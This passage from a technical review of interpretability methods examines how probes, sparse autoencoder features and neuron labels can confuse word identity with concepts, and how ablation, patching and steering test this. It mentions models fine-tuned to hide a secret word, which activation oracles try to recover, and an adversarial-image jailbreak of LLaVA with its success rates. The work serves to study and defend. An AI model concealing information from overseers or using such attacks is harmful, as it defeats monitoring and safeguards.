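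Testing a probe on words that never occurred in training rules out a memorised list. Control tasks don't work here, because a random label for a new word can't be predicted. A probe trained on "angry" and "furious" may still classify "livid" correctly only because the three words have similar input vectors. The embedding-layer probe should therefore be tested on the same words, and only the later probe's improvement over it is evidence for the concept. Unseen homographs are a stricter test, because the input vector for "bat" is the same in both meanings, though the words around it differ.

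Image and speech encoders have no embedding layer for words. The nearest substitute is to look up the words recognised in the image or transcribed from the speech in a language model's embedding layer, and train the baseline on those vectors.

### Word identity at different depths

Two studies of text-only models suggest that probing a deep layer, where the model could already have turned words into meanings, helps less with this problem than one might expect.

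Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, examined 25 models and six languages. At every layer, they trained one probe to predict a word's dictionary form ("walk" for "walked") and another to predict its inflection, such as plural or past tense. In English, linear probes predicted the dictionary form with 80 to 100% accuracy in early layers and were less accurate in deeper ones, though large text-generating models lost less accuracy. Accuracy on the dictionary form fell from 95% to 25% in Turkish but was still 60 to 80% in later layers in Russian and Chinese. Accuracy on inflection stayed at about 90 to 100% in English at every depth.

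Selectivity was near zero for dictionary forms and 0.4 to 0.6 for inflection. Li and Subramani infer that the high early accuracy on dictionary forms mostly reflects surface correlations. But some of the gap comes from differences between the tasks. There are thousands of dictionary forms, each covering only a few spellings, so a probe has to learn them one at a time, as it does random labels, whereas one rule about past tense covers thousands of verbs. Li and Subramani acknowledge that the number of classes and the rarity of many words could explain part of the difference.

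A probe for spiders may have low selectivity even when the model represents spiders well, because only a few words name them. High selectivity is evidence that a probe hasn't memorised individual words, but it doesn't rule out a probe that has learned a whole class of words. A probe for anger, for example, may have high selectivity because it has learned what angry words have in common.

Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, asked whether activations group sentences by meaning or by wording. They used ordinary and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, plus two models trained specifically to place similar texts close together. Each test item has three sentences:

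- an anchor, a: "A motorcycle is parked inside of a building."
- a paraphrase, p: "The building contains the parked motorcycle."
- a distractor, d: "A motorcycle is parked outside of a building."

A layer passes if the anchor and the paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the distractor:

distance(a, p) < min[distance(a, d), distance(p, d)].

The researchers tested the models on 4,752 items from an image-caption dataset, using only the text, and on 125,000 comparisons built from 5,000 factual statements. Shared wording caused failures throughout the models, though fewer in late layers. The two models trained on similarity were almost perfect on the factual statements, where a different name is usually enough to identify the distractor, but did poorly on captions in which only an attribute or a relation had changed.

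A separate set of probes tested how well each token could be identified from its activation. These probes multiply the activation by a learned matrix and pick the token whose input vector points in the most similar direction. They did best in the earliest layers and worst in roughly the middle half of the network, then partly recovered before declining again near the output. Yet shared wording distorted the distance test most in the middle layers, about 40 to 60% of the way through.

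These results can both be true because the tests measure different things. The probe has to identify the exact token, while a distance reflects everything two sentences share, including topic, grammar and word order. The motorcycle distractor resembles its anchor in all of these. Some direction could still separate meanings even when paraphrases are far apart, although Rizwan and colleagues found that scores on several semantic benchmarks, including ones with trained linear classifiers, also fell in the middle layers. At the least, we can't assume that a concept probe ignores wording at a layer just because tokens are hard to recover there.

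Li and Subramani found that a word's dictionary form gets harder to read from the model's representations with depth, whereas Rizwan and colleagues found that the exact token gets harder to read and then partly recovers. The studies used different targets, texts and probes, and Li and Subramani's main curves average over groups of models, which might hide a dip. Both studies found that word identity is easiest to read in the early layers.

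*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* removes word memorisation in another way, and follows the result through training. It used 19 saved stages of two small text-only models, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B, and 12 properties, including word frequency, grammatical class and broad categories of noun. For each property and layer, the procedure has four steps:

1. Train a linear probe on the real labels and another on a control task with one random label per word. (For properties of word sequences, each sequence gets the label.)
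2. Take the few directions that each probe uses.
3. Compute the gradient of the model's next-token loss, which gives the directions in which a small change to the activation would affect the loss most.
4. Find the share of the squared gradient that lies along each probe's directions, s_real and s_control.

The paper compares each share with the one expected for the same number of random directions, takes logarithms and subtracts. When the two probes use equally many directions, this simplifies to

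Concept Energy = log₂(s_real / s_control).

If the real probe's directions capture 4% of the squared gradient and the control probe's capture 2%, the Concept Energy is 1. In Pythia-1B, Concept Energy was positive in 59% of measurements during the first 32 training steps and in 90% from step 64 onwards. So the loss is usually more sensitive along the directions for the real property than along the directions for memorised words. The first clear peak in Concept Energy came before the steepest rise in selectivity for 11 of the 12 properties in the smaller model and 9 in the larger.

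The study subtracts only what a probe can learn when each word has one random label, so directions that track a class of words could still count as a concept. The properties it tests mostly belong to single words or short sequences, which makes them quite different from anger or deception. The gradient measures sensitivity to small changes, so showing that the model uses the directions requires an intervention.

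### Near-perfect probes and grouped splits

A probe may reach nearly 100% accuracy by detecting where its examples came from. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B, a text-only model, to keep a secret word. They used five words ("book", "flag", "leaf", "moon" and "wave") and trained four copies for each, with different recipes. The study mainly tests whether activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, can name the secret word.

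To check that the activations contained the secret, the researchers trained logistic regression probes to tell the five words and the original model apart. With about 2,100 examples per probe, accuracy was between 98.3% and 100% at every layer and for every type of prompt, including prompts unrelated to the secret, such as "What is 15 times 27?" Guessing would give 16.7%.

Bersia and Gaintseva split the examples at random, so the probe trained and tested on activations from the same 20 copies of the model. Fine-tuning leaves each copy with small, stable peculiarities, and a probe could learn which peculiarities go with which word even if the model no longer represents a leaf while it multiplies. They acknowledge this and claim only that the activations contain a reliable signature of the model they came from. Another of their methods translates the average change in activations into the model's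 vocabulary. On unrelated prompts it often had trouble finding the secret word, and in some settings it did about as well as with shuffled labels.

A grouped split removes this shortcut by keeping all the examples from one source on the same side. Here the probe would train on three copies for each word and be tested on the fourth, with each copy held out in turn. Bersia and Gaintseva came close to this when they trained probes on one combination of recipe and prompt type and tested them on others. They report that the probes could read the secret across many of these combinations, but the test left out the unrelated prompts. Evidence that doesn't depend on the probes comes from an oracle trained only on the original model, which had never encountered the copies' peculiarities. It named the secret exactly in 93% of cases when cooperative copies were giving hints.

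Even a grouped split wouldn't separate the concept of a leaf from the word "leaf", since all four copies have the same secret word. Separating them would require a copy with a different word for the same thing, such as "foliage".

Any source that supplies several examples should form a group. In multimodal data, these sources include speakers, photo shoots, films, fonts and synthetic voices. The number of groups is a better guide to the amount of independent evidence than the number of activations. In this study, 2,100 activations came from 21 models.

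### What a failed linear probe shows

When a linear probe fails, the model may still represent the information in a form that the probe's labels don't match. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026), which reviews the idea that networks represent features as directions, describes an example from a small transformer trained on moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece were right only 62 to 75% of the time, but probes for whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99%.

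Anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert between describing a piece as "mine" or "yours" and describing it as black or white. But a piece is black if it is "mine" on black's turn or "yours" on white's turn, and no single weighted sum can express that rule. Similarly, a failed probe for "there is an iPod in the picture" could mean that the model encodes a closely related concept, such as whether the picture matches its caption.

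Some representations don't lie along a line. Lee and colleagues cite evidence that GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle, so no single direction can both order the days and keep Sunday next to Monday. An older type of network represents a token's position by concentric shells, and a flat boundary can't separate an inner shell from the one around it. A probe with a hidden layer might succeed in such cases, but it can also memorise more words, which makes the control tasks even more important.

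A probe can also fail because of too few examples, noisy labels, or the wrong layer or token position. Running the same procedure on a property that the activations almost certainly encode, such as word identity in an early layer, can help narrow down the cause. If that fails too, the problem is probably in the procedure.

A failed probe shows that this kind of classifier, with this much data, couldn't detect the property as labelled at that location in the model. That is enough to reject the probe as a monitor, but not to conclude that the model lacks the concept. Lee and colleagues argue that any claim about linear representation, positive or negative, holds only for a particular model, location, feature definition and dataset.

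## Checking whether a neuron or sparse feature responds to more than words

A researcher who trains a probe starts with a concept and looks for it in the activations. A researcher studying a neuron or sparse feature starts with the unit, looks at some inputs that activate it, and labels it by what they have in common. The label therefore depends on which inputs the researcher looks at. These are usually the ones that activate the unit most strongly, and in ordinary data they often contain both a thing and its name.

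### The CLIP neurons of 2021

Goh and colleagues, who found CLIP's "Spider-Man" neuron, framed their study around human neurons like the "Halle Berry" one, which researchers reported in 2005 after recording from electrodes in the brains of epilepsy patients. Neuroscientists have since called such neurons concept cells. Goh and colleagues looked for counterparts in the last convolutional layer of CLIP's image network. For each neuron, they gathered the pictures that activated it most, the English words that did so when printed as images, and synthetic pictures optimised to activate it. They judged 76% of a sample of 50 neurons interpretable.

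An older image classifier, Inception v1, has a neuron that responds to photographs of faces but hardly to drawings of faces or to writing. CLIP's neurons respond to a much wider range of inputs. Its region neurons respond to the names of countries and cities, to local architecture and to the corresponding part of an unlabelled world map. A happiness neuron responds to smiles and to words like "joy". Every version of CLIP the researchers examined had a neuron for Donald Trump. It responds to photographs, caricatures and campaign hats, and more weakly to Mike Pence.

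Some of these neurons seem to respond to what a word means. A neuron for positivity is active for pictures of "Thank You", "Merci", "Danke" and the Indonesian "Selamat", which have little spelling in common. Other neurons seem to group unrelated things because their names are spelled alike. One responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, and another, for angels, also responds to "Los Angeles" and to California on a map. Goh and colleagues haven't ruled out coincidence, but if spelling is the link, testing the first of these neurons only on photographs of Philadelphia wouldn't reveal it.

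CLIP's finance neuron responds to pictures of piggy banks and to the string "$$$". OpenAI reported that activating it could make CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank. The neuron can't be matching the letters of "piggy bank", since "$$$" contains none of them. It could represent money as a topic, which the dollar signs call up, or it could mistakenly represent that a piggy bank is in the picture. Goh and colleagues lean towards the topic interpretation. They avoided the term "concept neurons" because it might encourage people to overinterpret their findings.

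"Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks" also examines weaker activations for a few neurons. The researchers sorted by hand about 650 pictures that activated the Trump neuron to different degrees. Among pictures that activated it by more than 30 standard deviations, over 90% were related to Trump. For an East Africa neuron, they labelled more than 400 pictures without seeing how strongly each had activated it. The strongest activations came from flags, country names and other national symbols. Medium activations, which are much more common and which a check of only the top pictures would miss, came mostly from people of African descent.

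These plots estimate how likely a picture is to show Trump when the neuron is active, not how likely the neuron is to be active when a picture shows Trump, so they can't reveal pictures of him that don't activate it. A further test partly addressed this by measuring the neuron's response to photographs of Trump and ten other people speaking at microphones, but the researchers had removed photographs without a clear view of the face.

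The study also found no neuron for San Francisco, although CLIP could often recognise photographs taken there. OpenAI suspected that a direction or some more complex pattern across many neurons carried this information. Single neurons can also combine several concepts. *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2024) used a short list of texts to describe each neuron's effect on the output of a transformer version of CLIP. Many lists mixed unrelated things, such as ships and cars. One neuron's list included falling snowflakes and a holiday service, along with the words "frost", "closings" and "advent". The natural label for this neuron, "snow", would cover only part of the list.

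### How sparse features get their labels

A sparse autoencoder tries to separate such mixtures by using many more units than are active at any one time. It takes an activation h and computes

f = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc),

ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec,

where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each entry of f is the activation of one sparse feature, and the matching column of W_dec is the feature's direction. Training adjusts the weights to minimise

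‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ f_i,

so the network has to reconstruct the activation while paying a price for every feature it uses. Some versions drop the penalty and simply keep the K largest features. (A transcoder has the same structure, but learns to predict a later activation from an earlier one.)

Sparse autoencoders are trained without labels, so someone has to name thousands of features afterwards. A quick way to do this in a model like CLIP is to compare each feature's direction with the text encoder's vectors for a list of words and pick the nearest word. In *Conceptualizing Embeddings*, Kubaty, Marszałek and colleagues (2026) label units this way, though they get the units by rotating a vision-language model's output vectors instead of training a sparse autoencoder. Their unit 347 got the label "lure", and the pictures that activate it most show freshly caught fish and people with fishing equipment.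 Kubaty and colleagues take this as a sign that the unit represents a stable visual concept.

"Fishing" would fit these pictures better than "lure". A nearest-word method always returns a word from its list, even if none fits well. The pictures also don't show whether the unit would respond to a lure in a shop window, the printed word "lure" or a sentence about the lure of money. In the same study, people picked this method's words as relevant to a picture more often than a rival method's. That supports using the words to describe pictures, but it doesn't test separately whether the units respond to the concept and to its name.

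### Scoring a feature over the crossed cells

Test material in which the concept and its word vary separately makes it possible to count both kinds of error. After choosing a threshold above which the feature counts as active, a researcher computes

precision = active items that contain the concept / all active items,

recall = active items that contain the concept / all items that contain the concept.

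The first four columns of numbers in the table below give the share of items in each cell that activate an invented feature. The next column gives the feature's precision and recall when every cell has the same number of items, and the last column gives them for 1,000 ordinary pictures, of which 90 show a labelled iPod, 10 an unlabelled iPod, 10 the word alone and 890 neither.

| Behaviour of the feature | Both | Concept only | Word only | Neither | Precision / recall, equal cells | Precision / recall, ordinary pictures |
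|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly follows the concept | 100% | 90% | 10% | 0% | 95% / 95% | 99% / 99% |
| Mostly follows the word | 100% | 10% | 90% | 0% | 55% / 55% | 91% / 91% |
| Needs both | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% / 50% | 100% / 90% |
| Needs either one | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 67% / 100% | 91% / 100% |

On ordinary pictures, all four features score at least 90% on both measures. The feature that needs both cues is never active without an iPod, so its top examples would all show iPods, even though it misses every iPod without a label.

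Whether a response to a written word alone counts as an error depends on the claim being tested. If the claim is that a feature tracks the presence of an iPod, responding to a card that reads "iPod" is an error. If the claim is that it tracks the concept in any form, that response is correct, and the errors to look for are responses to "tripod" or to a nonsense string.

The threshold also affects what a neuron appears to detect. The East Africa neuron would look like a detector of people at a low threshold and of flags and names at a high one. Reporting the scores at several thresholds is safer, as is choosing any single threshold using items that don't appear in the final test.

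A model may still represent a concept when one unit has low recall for it, because other units may respond to the examples that this one misses. Gandelsman and colleagues note that many of CLIP's neurons encode the same concept. They also measured the part of each neuron's effect that reaches the output through later attention heads, and found that it was significant for less than 2% of images. For every neuron in a layer, they then kept this effect on those images and replaced it with its average on the rest, which hardly changed CLIP's accuracy. The strongest examples may therefore be a fair guide to what a neuron contributes to classification, though a poor guide to everything that activates it.

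### Inserting a feature's favourite words into unrelated text

A more direct test is to insert the words that most activate a feature into text where the concept is absent. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) did this with text-only models in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* Earlier work had interpreted some features as representing reasoning because they were more active on written chains of reasoning than on other text. But chains of reasoning are also full of words like "wait", "but" and "let".

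The researchers compared 1,000 passages from each of two collections of worked reasoning, one on hard mathematics problems and one on general questions, with 1,000 passages of general web text. They scored each feature by its highest activation anywhere in a passage and ranked the features by Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. They selected the 100 features with the largest d as candidates. For each candidate, they found the words and short phrases with the highest average activation and inserted a few into the web text. Their methods included putting three words at the start, scattering them through the passage, replacing existing words with them, and inserting either phrases or words with their usual preceding context. They then calculated Cohen's d between the passages with and without the insertions, and classified each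 feature by the largest shift that any method produced.

The results varied considerably between models. The table shows the two extremes, both from layer 22 with the mathematics problems.

| Largest shift from insertion | Gemma-3-12B: features out of 100 | Gemma-3-4B: features out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Large (d of 0.8 or more) | 23 | 63 |
| Medium (0.5 to 0.8) | 6 | 9 |
| Small (0.2 to 0.5) | 16 | 18 |
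| Negligible or not significant | 55 | 10 |

Ma and colleagues report that 45% to 90% of the candidates respond to inserted words. That range includes features that shift only slightly, which could respond mostly to something else. Across the main models, layers and collections, 23% to 66% of the candidates show large shifts. Taking the strongest result from several methods also makes every feature more likely to look word-driven.

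Cohen's d also compares the shift in activation with the variation between passages, rather than with the feature's response to real reasoning. Suppose inserting the words raises the average activation from 0 to 0.5, and the standard deviation is 0.5. Then d is 1, which counts as a large shift. But if real reasoning activates the feature at 10, the inserted words produce only a twentieth of that response. A researcher should therefore report the activation after insertion as a share of the activation on real examples of the concept.

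The comparison passages had no insertions, so some of the shift could come from disrupting the text. Inserting other common words in the same places would control for this. For a feature labelled "anger", it would also help to insert strings that resemble its most activating words but differ in meaning. If "furious" in a gardening article activates the feature, the word may have made the model represent the concept of anger, but if "curious" activates it equally strongly, the spelling is the better explanation.

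Typographic attacks apply the same idea to pictures. Writing "$$$" across a photograph of a dog adds a string that strongly activates the finance neuron to an unrelated image. As a test, a researcher could show the model a long list of printed words, find the ones that most activate a given feature, and add them to photographs that have nothing to do with the concept. Nonsense strings of the same size and in the same position would show how much of the response comes from writing in general. For speech, the researcher could splice a spoken word into a recording on another subject, using the same speaker's voice.

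### Looking for cases of the concept that leave the feature inactive

A feature may pass the insertion test and still depend on a longer phrase, a writing style or some other regularity. Ma and colleagues therefore examined the features for which insertion had made little difference, taking at most 20 from each combination of model, layer and collection. They gave Gemini 3 Pro each feature's top words and strongest examples, and had it guess what the feature was responding to. Gemini then wrote two kinds of counterexample:

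- texts without reasoning that fit the guess, which counted if they activated the feature at more than half its maximum on the original examples;
- paraphrases of the feature's strongest reasoning examples, which counted if the activation stayed below a twentieth of that maximum.

Gemini had up to ten rounds to find three of each, then judged the feature based on all the evidence. Of the 248 features tested, it classified none as a genuine reasoning feature and 236 as confounds with high confidence. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or "I need to figure out", and others to formal phrases such as "The problem asks".

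The paraphrases are a good way to look for missed cases because they start from examples known to activate the feature. If the feature becomes almost inactive when only the wording changes, the reasoning alone was not enough to activate it. But this depends on the paraphrase preserving the reasoning. A passage that reads "Wait, that can't be right" may be correcting a mistake, and a smoother version might drop the correction along with the "wait", so independent readers would need to check that the reasoning is still there.

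A search with up to ten rounds of feedback is also a demanding test, and it may find three strong false alarms and three clear misses for almost any feature. A verdict of "not genuine" would therefore be more informative alongside results from the same search on a feature whose meaning is not in dispute, such as one for a particular programming language. The error rates in the crossed cells matter as well, because six counterexamples don't show how often the feature goes wrong on material that wasn't written to make it fail.

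Ma and colleagues give a reason to expect sparse features to favour cue words. In their simplified model, activations during reasoning have two parts. One lies along a single direction and represents a recurring cue such as "wait". The other is spread randomly over many directions and represents all the different ways of reasoning. For a fixed set of perpendicular directions, the sparsity penalty shrinks every coordinate by λ/2 and sets any smaller than λ/2 to zero.

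Suppose the cue has length 1 and the other part has a typical length of 1, spread over 100 directions, so each of its coordinates is about 0.1. With λ = 0.6, the cue's coordinate falls from 1 to 0.7. The other coordinates remain nonzero only if they exceed 0.3, which happens about 0.3% of the time. On average, less than 0.3% of that part's squared length remains, compared with 49% for the cue. The autoencoder would then have a strong feature for "wait" and almost nothing for the other part, although both were equally large in the model. The same could happen with anger, which has a few common names and many forms.

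The calculation assumes that the autoencoder already has the right directions, so it doesn't describe how training finds them. It also doesn't rule out that many weaker features together carry information about reasoning, or that one feature responds to both the cue and the reasoning. Ma and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities. Their conclusion is about single features chosen by comparing two kinds of text, so the model may still represent reasoning.

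### Features that respond to both images and text

Because CLIP's image and text encoders produce vectors in the same space, a researcher can compare how strongly a feature responds to a picture and to its caption. Yan, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Cross-Modal Alignment*, introduced the Modality Dominance Score for this purpose. For feature d and M image-caption pairs, it is

R(d) = (1/M) Σᵢ |image activationᵢ| / (|image activationᵢ| + |caption activationᵢ|).

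A feature that responds only to images scores 1, and one that responds only to captions scores 0. Using more than 10,000 pairs, Yan and colleagues scored the individual numbers in CLIP's output vectors and the features of a sparse autoencoder trained on the outputs of both encoders. They called a feature image-dominant if its score was more than one standard deviation above the average for all features, text-dominant if more than one standard deviation below, and cross-modal, or shared, if in between.

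The image-dominant units examined responded to things like repeated patterns and blue water. One text-dominant unit responded to captions about affectionate couples, and another to expressions of strong emotion, including words like "terrifying" and exclamation marks. Shared units responded to outdoor scenes and people doing outdoor activities, in both pictures and captions.

As a check, the researchers removed each group of units and trained simple classifiers on the remaining ones. Removing the image-dominant units lowered accuracy on images from 77.6% to 75.0%, while removing the same number of random units lowered it to 75.7%. Removing the text-dominant units lowered accuracy on text from 71.3% to 68.3%, compared with 69.3% for random units. As expected, removing the dominant units reduced accuracy more than removing random ones, but only by 0.7 points for images and 1.0 for text.

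It isn't clear how common shared features are. Yan and colleagues describe them as the majority, but the removal test had 426 image-dominant units, 554 text-dominant ones and only 44 shared ones. These counts can't come from the stated cut-offs of one standard deviation above and below the average. To balance 554 scores below the lower cut-off, the 426 scores above the upper one would have to be at least 1.2 standard deviations above the average, on average. Scores that spread out would have a larger standard deviation than the one used to sort them, so the removal test probably used different cut-offs.

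A shared feature needn't represent a concept, because the score averages over pairs and ignores what they are about. Suppose a feature responds only to the picture in half of the pairs and only to the caption in the other half. Its ratio is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so it scores 0.5, although it never responds to both a picture and its own caption. The "shared" range is also centred on the average feature's score rather than on 0.5, and CLIP's scores lean towards images, so a feature that responds somewhat more to images can count as shared.

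A feature that responds to both a picture and its caption may only be matching letters, since web captions often repeat writing in the image. A feature for the letters i-p-o-d would respond to a photograph of a box with "iPod" printed on it and to "iPod" in the caption. It would score close to 0.5, because the score measures which encoder a feature responds to, and a picture of a word enters through the image encoder just as a picture of an object does.

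Another of Yan and colleagues' experiments suggests that text-dominant features respond to writing in pictures. They altered a harmless landscape photograph so that CLIP's vector for it resembled the vector for a picture of a written harmful request. When they gave such photographs to LLaVA-1.5-7B, a multimodal language model, with the same request as text, the attack succeeded 73.26% of the time. They then altered the photographs again to make a chosen group of features resemble those of a benign image. The success rate fell to 24.89% when they used text-dominant features, 35.44% with shared ones, 54.28% with a random selection and 62.71% with image-dominant ones. All of these features came from the image encoder, so a low score doesn't mean a feature is inactive for images.

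The score would be more informative if it were calculated on pairs in which the photograph contains no writing and the caption describes the object without naming it, as in "the gadget that held all her songs". A feature that responds to the letters of the object's name would then have nothing to respond to in the photographs or the captions. The feature should also respond more strongly to a photograph and its own description than to photographs and descriptions of other objects, which would rule out a feature that responds to different things in pictures and in text. A feature for music in general could still pass this test, so the other objects should include headphones and a record player.

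## Intervening to see what the representation does in the model

A feature can respond to iPods in every form without influencing what the model writes, so researchers test for influence by changing the feature's activation and observing the output. How the output changes is also evidence about what the feature represents, because spelling and exact copying depend on a word's letters, while translation, paraphrase and inference depend on its meaning.

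### Three ways to change an activation

When v is a unit vector (a vector of length 1), the formula for ablating it from an activation h simplifies to

h′ = h − (h·v)v.

If v has length 1, replacing h with h − (h·v)v changes the score from h·v to h·v − (h·v)(v·v) = 0 and leaves everything at right angles to v the same. A score of zero may be unusual, so researchers often set the score to its average m over ordinary inputs instead, which gives h − (h·v)v + mv. They can also replace the whole output of an attention head or neuron with its average, a method called mean ablation.

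Patching needn't replace a whole activation. Copying only the part along v from one input (the source) to another (the target) gives

h′_target = h_target + (h_source·v − h_target·v)v.

Steering is still h′ = h + αv, and α sets its strength.

Suppose that v is a direction labelled "iPod" in a language model. The two main hypotheses about it make different predictions.

| Intervention | If v tracks the word form | If v tracks the concept |
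|---|---|---|
| Ablation | The model misspells "iPod" or fails to copy it, but can still say what "the gadget that held all her songs" is for | The model copies and spells "iPod", but can no longer say what the gadget is for |
| Patching from a sentence about an iPod into one about a stapler | The model writes "iPod" when repeating the second sentence, but still says that the object holds papers together | The model says that the object plays music, in whatever language the question uses |
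| Steering | The token "iPod" becomes more likely, while synonyms and translations hardly change | Songs, headphones and music players become more likely topics, even if the prompt forbids the name |

Real results are rarely this clear, because activating a word's representation can also activate the concept's, and vice versa. If a researcher adds a word direction in an early layer, later layers may retrieve its meaning as they would for a written word, and the model will start writing about music. Adding a concept direction near the output will usually make the concept's name more likely. Lee and colleagues cite a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that makes the model write about the bridge when its activation is increased. Either hypothesis could explain that result. An intervention is more informative if it changes spelling but not inference, or the reverse.

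### Patching a concept across languages

Translation is useful here because the concept stays the same while the word changes. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, patched activations between translation prompts in Llama 2 7B, a text-only model. One of their examples goes as follows:

1. Write a source prompt with five German–Italian word pairs, then the German word for "book" and a space for the Italian. Write a target prompt with five French–Chinese pairs, then the French word for "lemon".
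2. Run the model on the source prompt and save the activation at the last token after layer j.
3. Run the model on the target prompt, replace the activation at its last token after layer j with the saved one, and let the remaining layers run as usual.
4. Add up the probabilities of the first tokens of all acceptable words for each of four answers: "book" in Italian, "book" in Chinese, "lemon" in Italian and "lemon" in Chinese.
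5. Repeat this for every layer and for 200 pairs of prompts.

Patching at layers 0 to 11 changed nothing important, and the model still answered "lemon" in Chinese. At layers 12 to 16 it answered "lemon" in Italian, and from about layer 17 it answered "book" in Italian. So the output language seems to reach the last position before the concept does. A patch at layer 14 overwrites the language, but later layers still bring in the concept from the French word earlier in the target prompt, whereas a patch at layer 20 overwrites both the language and the concept.

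None of these patches produced the Chinese word for "book", which would have shown the concept moving without its language. Dumas and colleagues got that result by patching at the last token of the word to be translated, from layer j through the last layer. For every j up to 15, the model gave the Chinese word for "book" a high probability.

This still doesn't rule out a representation tied to a word. The patched activation might represent the German word "Buch", which the model then translates from German into Chinese. To test this, the researchers averaged activations for the same concept from five source prompts with different input and output languages. If each activation is the sum of a concept part and a language part, the average is

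z_concept + (1/5) Σ z_language.

Averaging a concept's representations across languages preserves the concept and blurs the language-specific parts together. Averaging the German, Dutch and Spanish representations of "book" raised the probability of the right Chinese word. If the model had only a separate version of "book" for each language, the average should have been a muddle. Averaging over different prompts in a single pair of languages did not raise the probability. Other models, including Llama 2 70B, Mistral 7B and the multilingual Aya 23 8B, also did better with the average across languages.

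Including Chinese among the five input languages weakens the test, because the average then contained an activation from the word the model had to produce, and copying could explain part of the rise. Dumas and colleagues avoided this problem in a further experiment, in which they patched averaged activations into a prompt asking for a definition in English, with no English among the source languages. The model's definitions were about as close to reference definitions as the ones it wrote when given the English word, or slightly closer. A definition has to describe the thing, so the letters of a foreign word would be little help unless the model also had access to the word's meaning.

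The concepts were simple, and those in the definition test came from a list of 200 picturable words. Dumas and colleagues acknowledge that more complex concepts might behave differently. Anger, for instance, is harder to picture than a lemon, and its translations may match less exactly.

### Separate heads for copying words and copying meanings

A transformer can repeat "waxwing" token by token or as a whole word. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found that text-only models use different attention heads for each.

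Their prompts repeat a sequence of random tokens. After the first copy comes a name or word such as "waxwing", which the model splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". After the second copy comes only "w". In a corrupted version of the prompt, other random tokens replace the first copy and its word, so the model has nothing to copy from. The researchers then patched one head's output from the intact prompt into the corrupted one, at the position just before the second "w". They computed

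concept-copying score = average of [P(second token, head patched) − P(second token, no patch)].

A head that makes "ax" more likely from that position has carried more than the next token. The token-copying score replaces the word with random tokens and measures the rise in the probability of the next token. A control tested whether any head carried two random tokens at once. Some did to a degree, but the largest such effect was at most a third of the largest effect for real names.

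The researchers then mean-ablated the highest-scoring heads of each kind while the model copied or translated lists of ten words. The table shows the results for Llama-2-7b.

| Task | Without the concept-copying heads | Without the token-copying heads |
|---|---|---|
| Translations, synonyms, antonyms | Accuracy falls | Little change |
| Copying nonsense tokens | Little change | Copying fails |
| Copying English words | Little change | Little change |

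With 32 token-copying heads ablated, Llama-2-7b paraphrased sentences it was supposed to repeat exactly. For example, it changed "comments to his lines" to "comments on his lines", and it moved other phrases around. Llama-3-8b rewrote a Python loop as a list comprehension. Results on the list tasks were similar in Llama-2-7b, Llama-3-8b and OLMo-2-7b, but ablating token-copying heads had less clear effects in Pythia-6.9b. The separation was also weaker for single-token words.

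Feucht and colleagues also repeated the cross-language patching with these heads alone. They took the outputs of 80 concept-copying heads from a Spanish–Italian prompt about "child" and put them into a Japanese–Chinese prompt about another word. Llama-2-7b then produced the Chinese for "child". Function vector heads help the model carry out the task in the prompt, and patching those instead changed the output language but not the concept. The two groups overlap somewhat, since the top-scoring concept-copying head in both Llama models is also the top function vector head.

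These heads can help to separate meaning from spelling inside an activation. A head reads an activation through one matrix, V, and writes the result back through another, O, so the product OV determines what information it passes on. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, added up these products for the top 80 concept-copying heads in Llama-2-7b:

L_concept = Σ O V.

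They built L_token from the token-copying heads in the same way. Multiplying an activation by either matrix leaves mostly the information copied by the heads that matrix was built from.

They tested the matrices with analogies. They multiplied the activations for "Athens", "Greece", "China" and "Beijing" by L_concept, then checked whether Athens − Greece + China was nearer to Beijing than to any other word in the set. Accuracy was 80% with the concept matrix, compared with 47% for the raw activations. The token matrix was better for changes in spelling, such as coding − code + dance = dancing. Both matrices worked for plural nouns, but only the token matrix worked for adding "s" to verbs. Keeping just the 256 strongest of each matrix's 4,096 components did not hurt performance on the tasks they tried, so the useful part seems to occupy a fairly small subspace.

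A researcher could pass a direction labelled "iPod" through both matrices and compare how much of it remains. More should remain after the token matrix if the direction tracks the word, and after the concept matrix if it tracks the concept. The matrices may stretch vectors by different amounts, so the researcher would also need to pass random directions through both as a baseline. The analogy results come from one model, and they show what information those heads can extract, but not that the model does analogies this way.

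### What drives a probe and what drives the output

The causes of a probe's score inside the model may differ from the causes of the model's next word. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, traced both in Gemma-2-2B, a text-only model. They replaced the model's MLPs with a transcoder, whose sparse features let them trace influence from one feature to the next. For each prompt, they built one graph of the features that contributed to a probe's score and another for the most likely next token. They then ablated the features found only in the probe's graph, only in the next-token graph, or in both.

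The table gives the average probe score after each ablation and, in brackets, how often the most likely next token changed.

| Probe | No ablation | Probe-only features removed | Output-only features removed | Shared features removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 102.5 | 41.3 (0%) | 101.8 (100%) | 36.5 (38%) |
| Sentiment | 28.3 | −12.1 (0%) | 28.7 (100%) | 0.6 (30%) |
| Reasoning | −21.4 | −16.4 (0%) | −20.9 (92%) | −11.2 (17%) |
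| Truthfulness | 41.9 | 29.8 (25%) | 41.8 (100%) | 2.9 (67%) |

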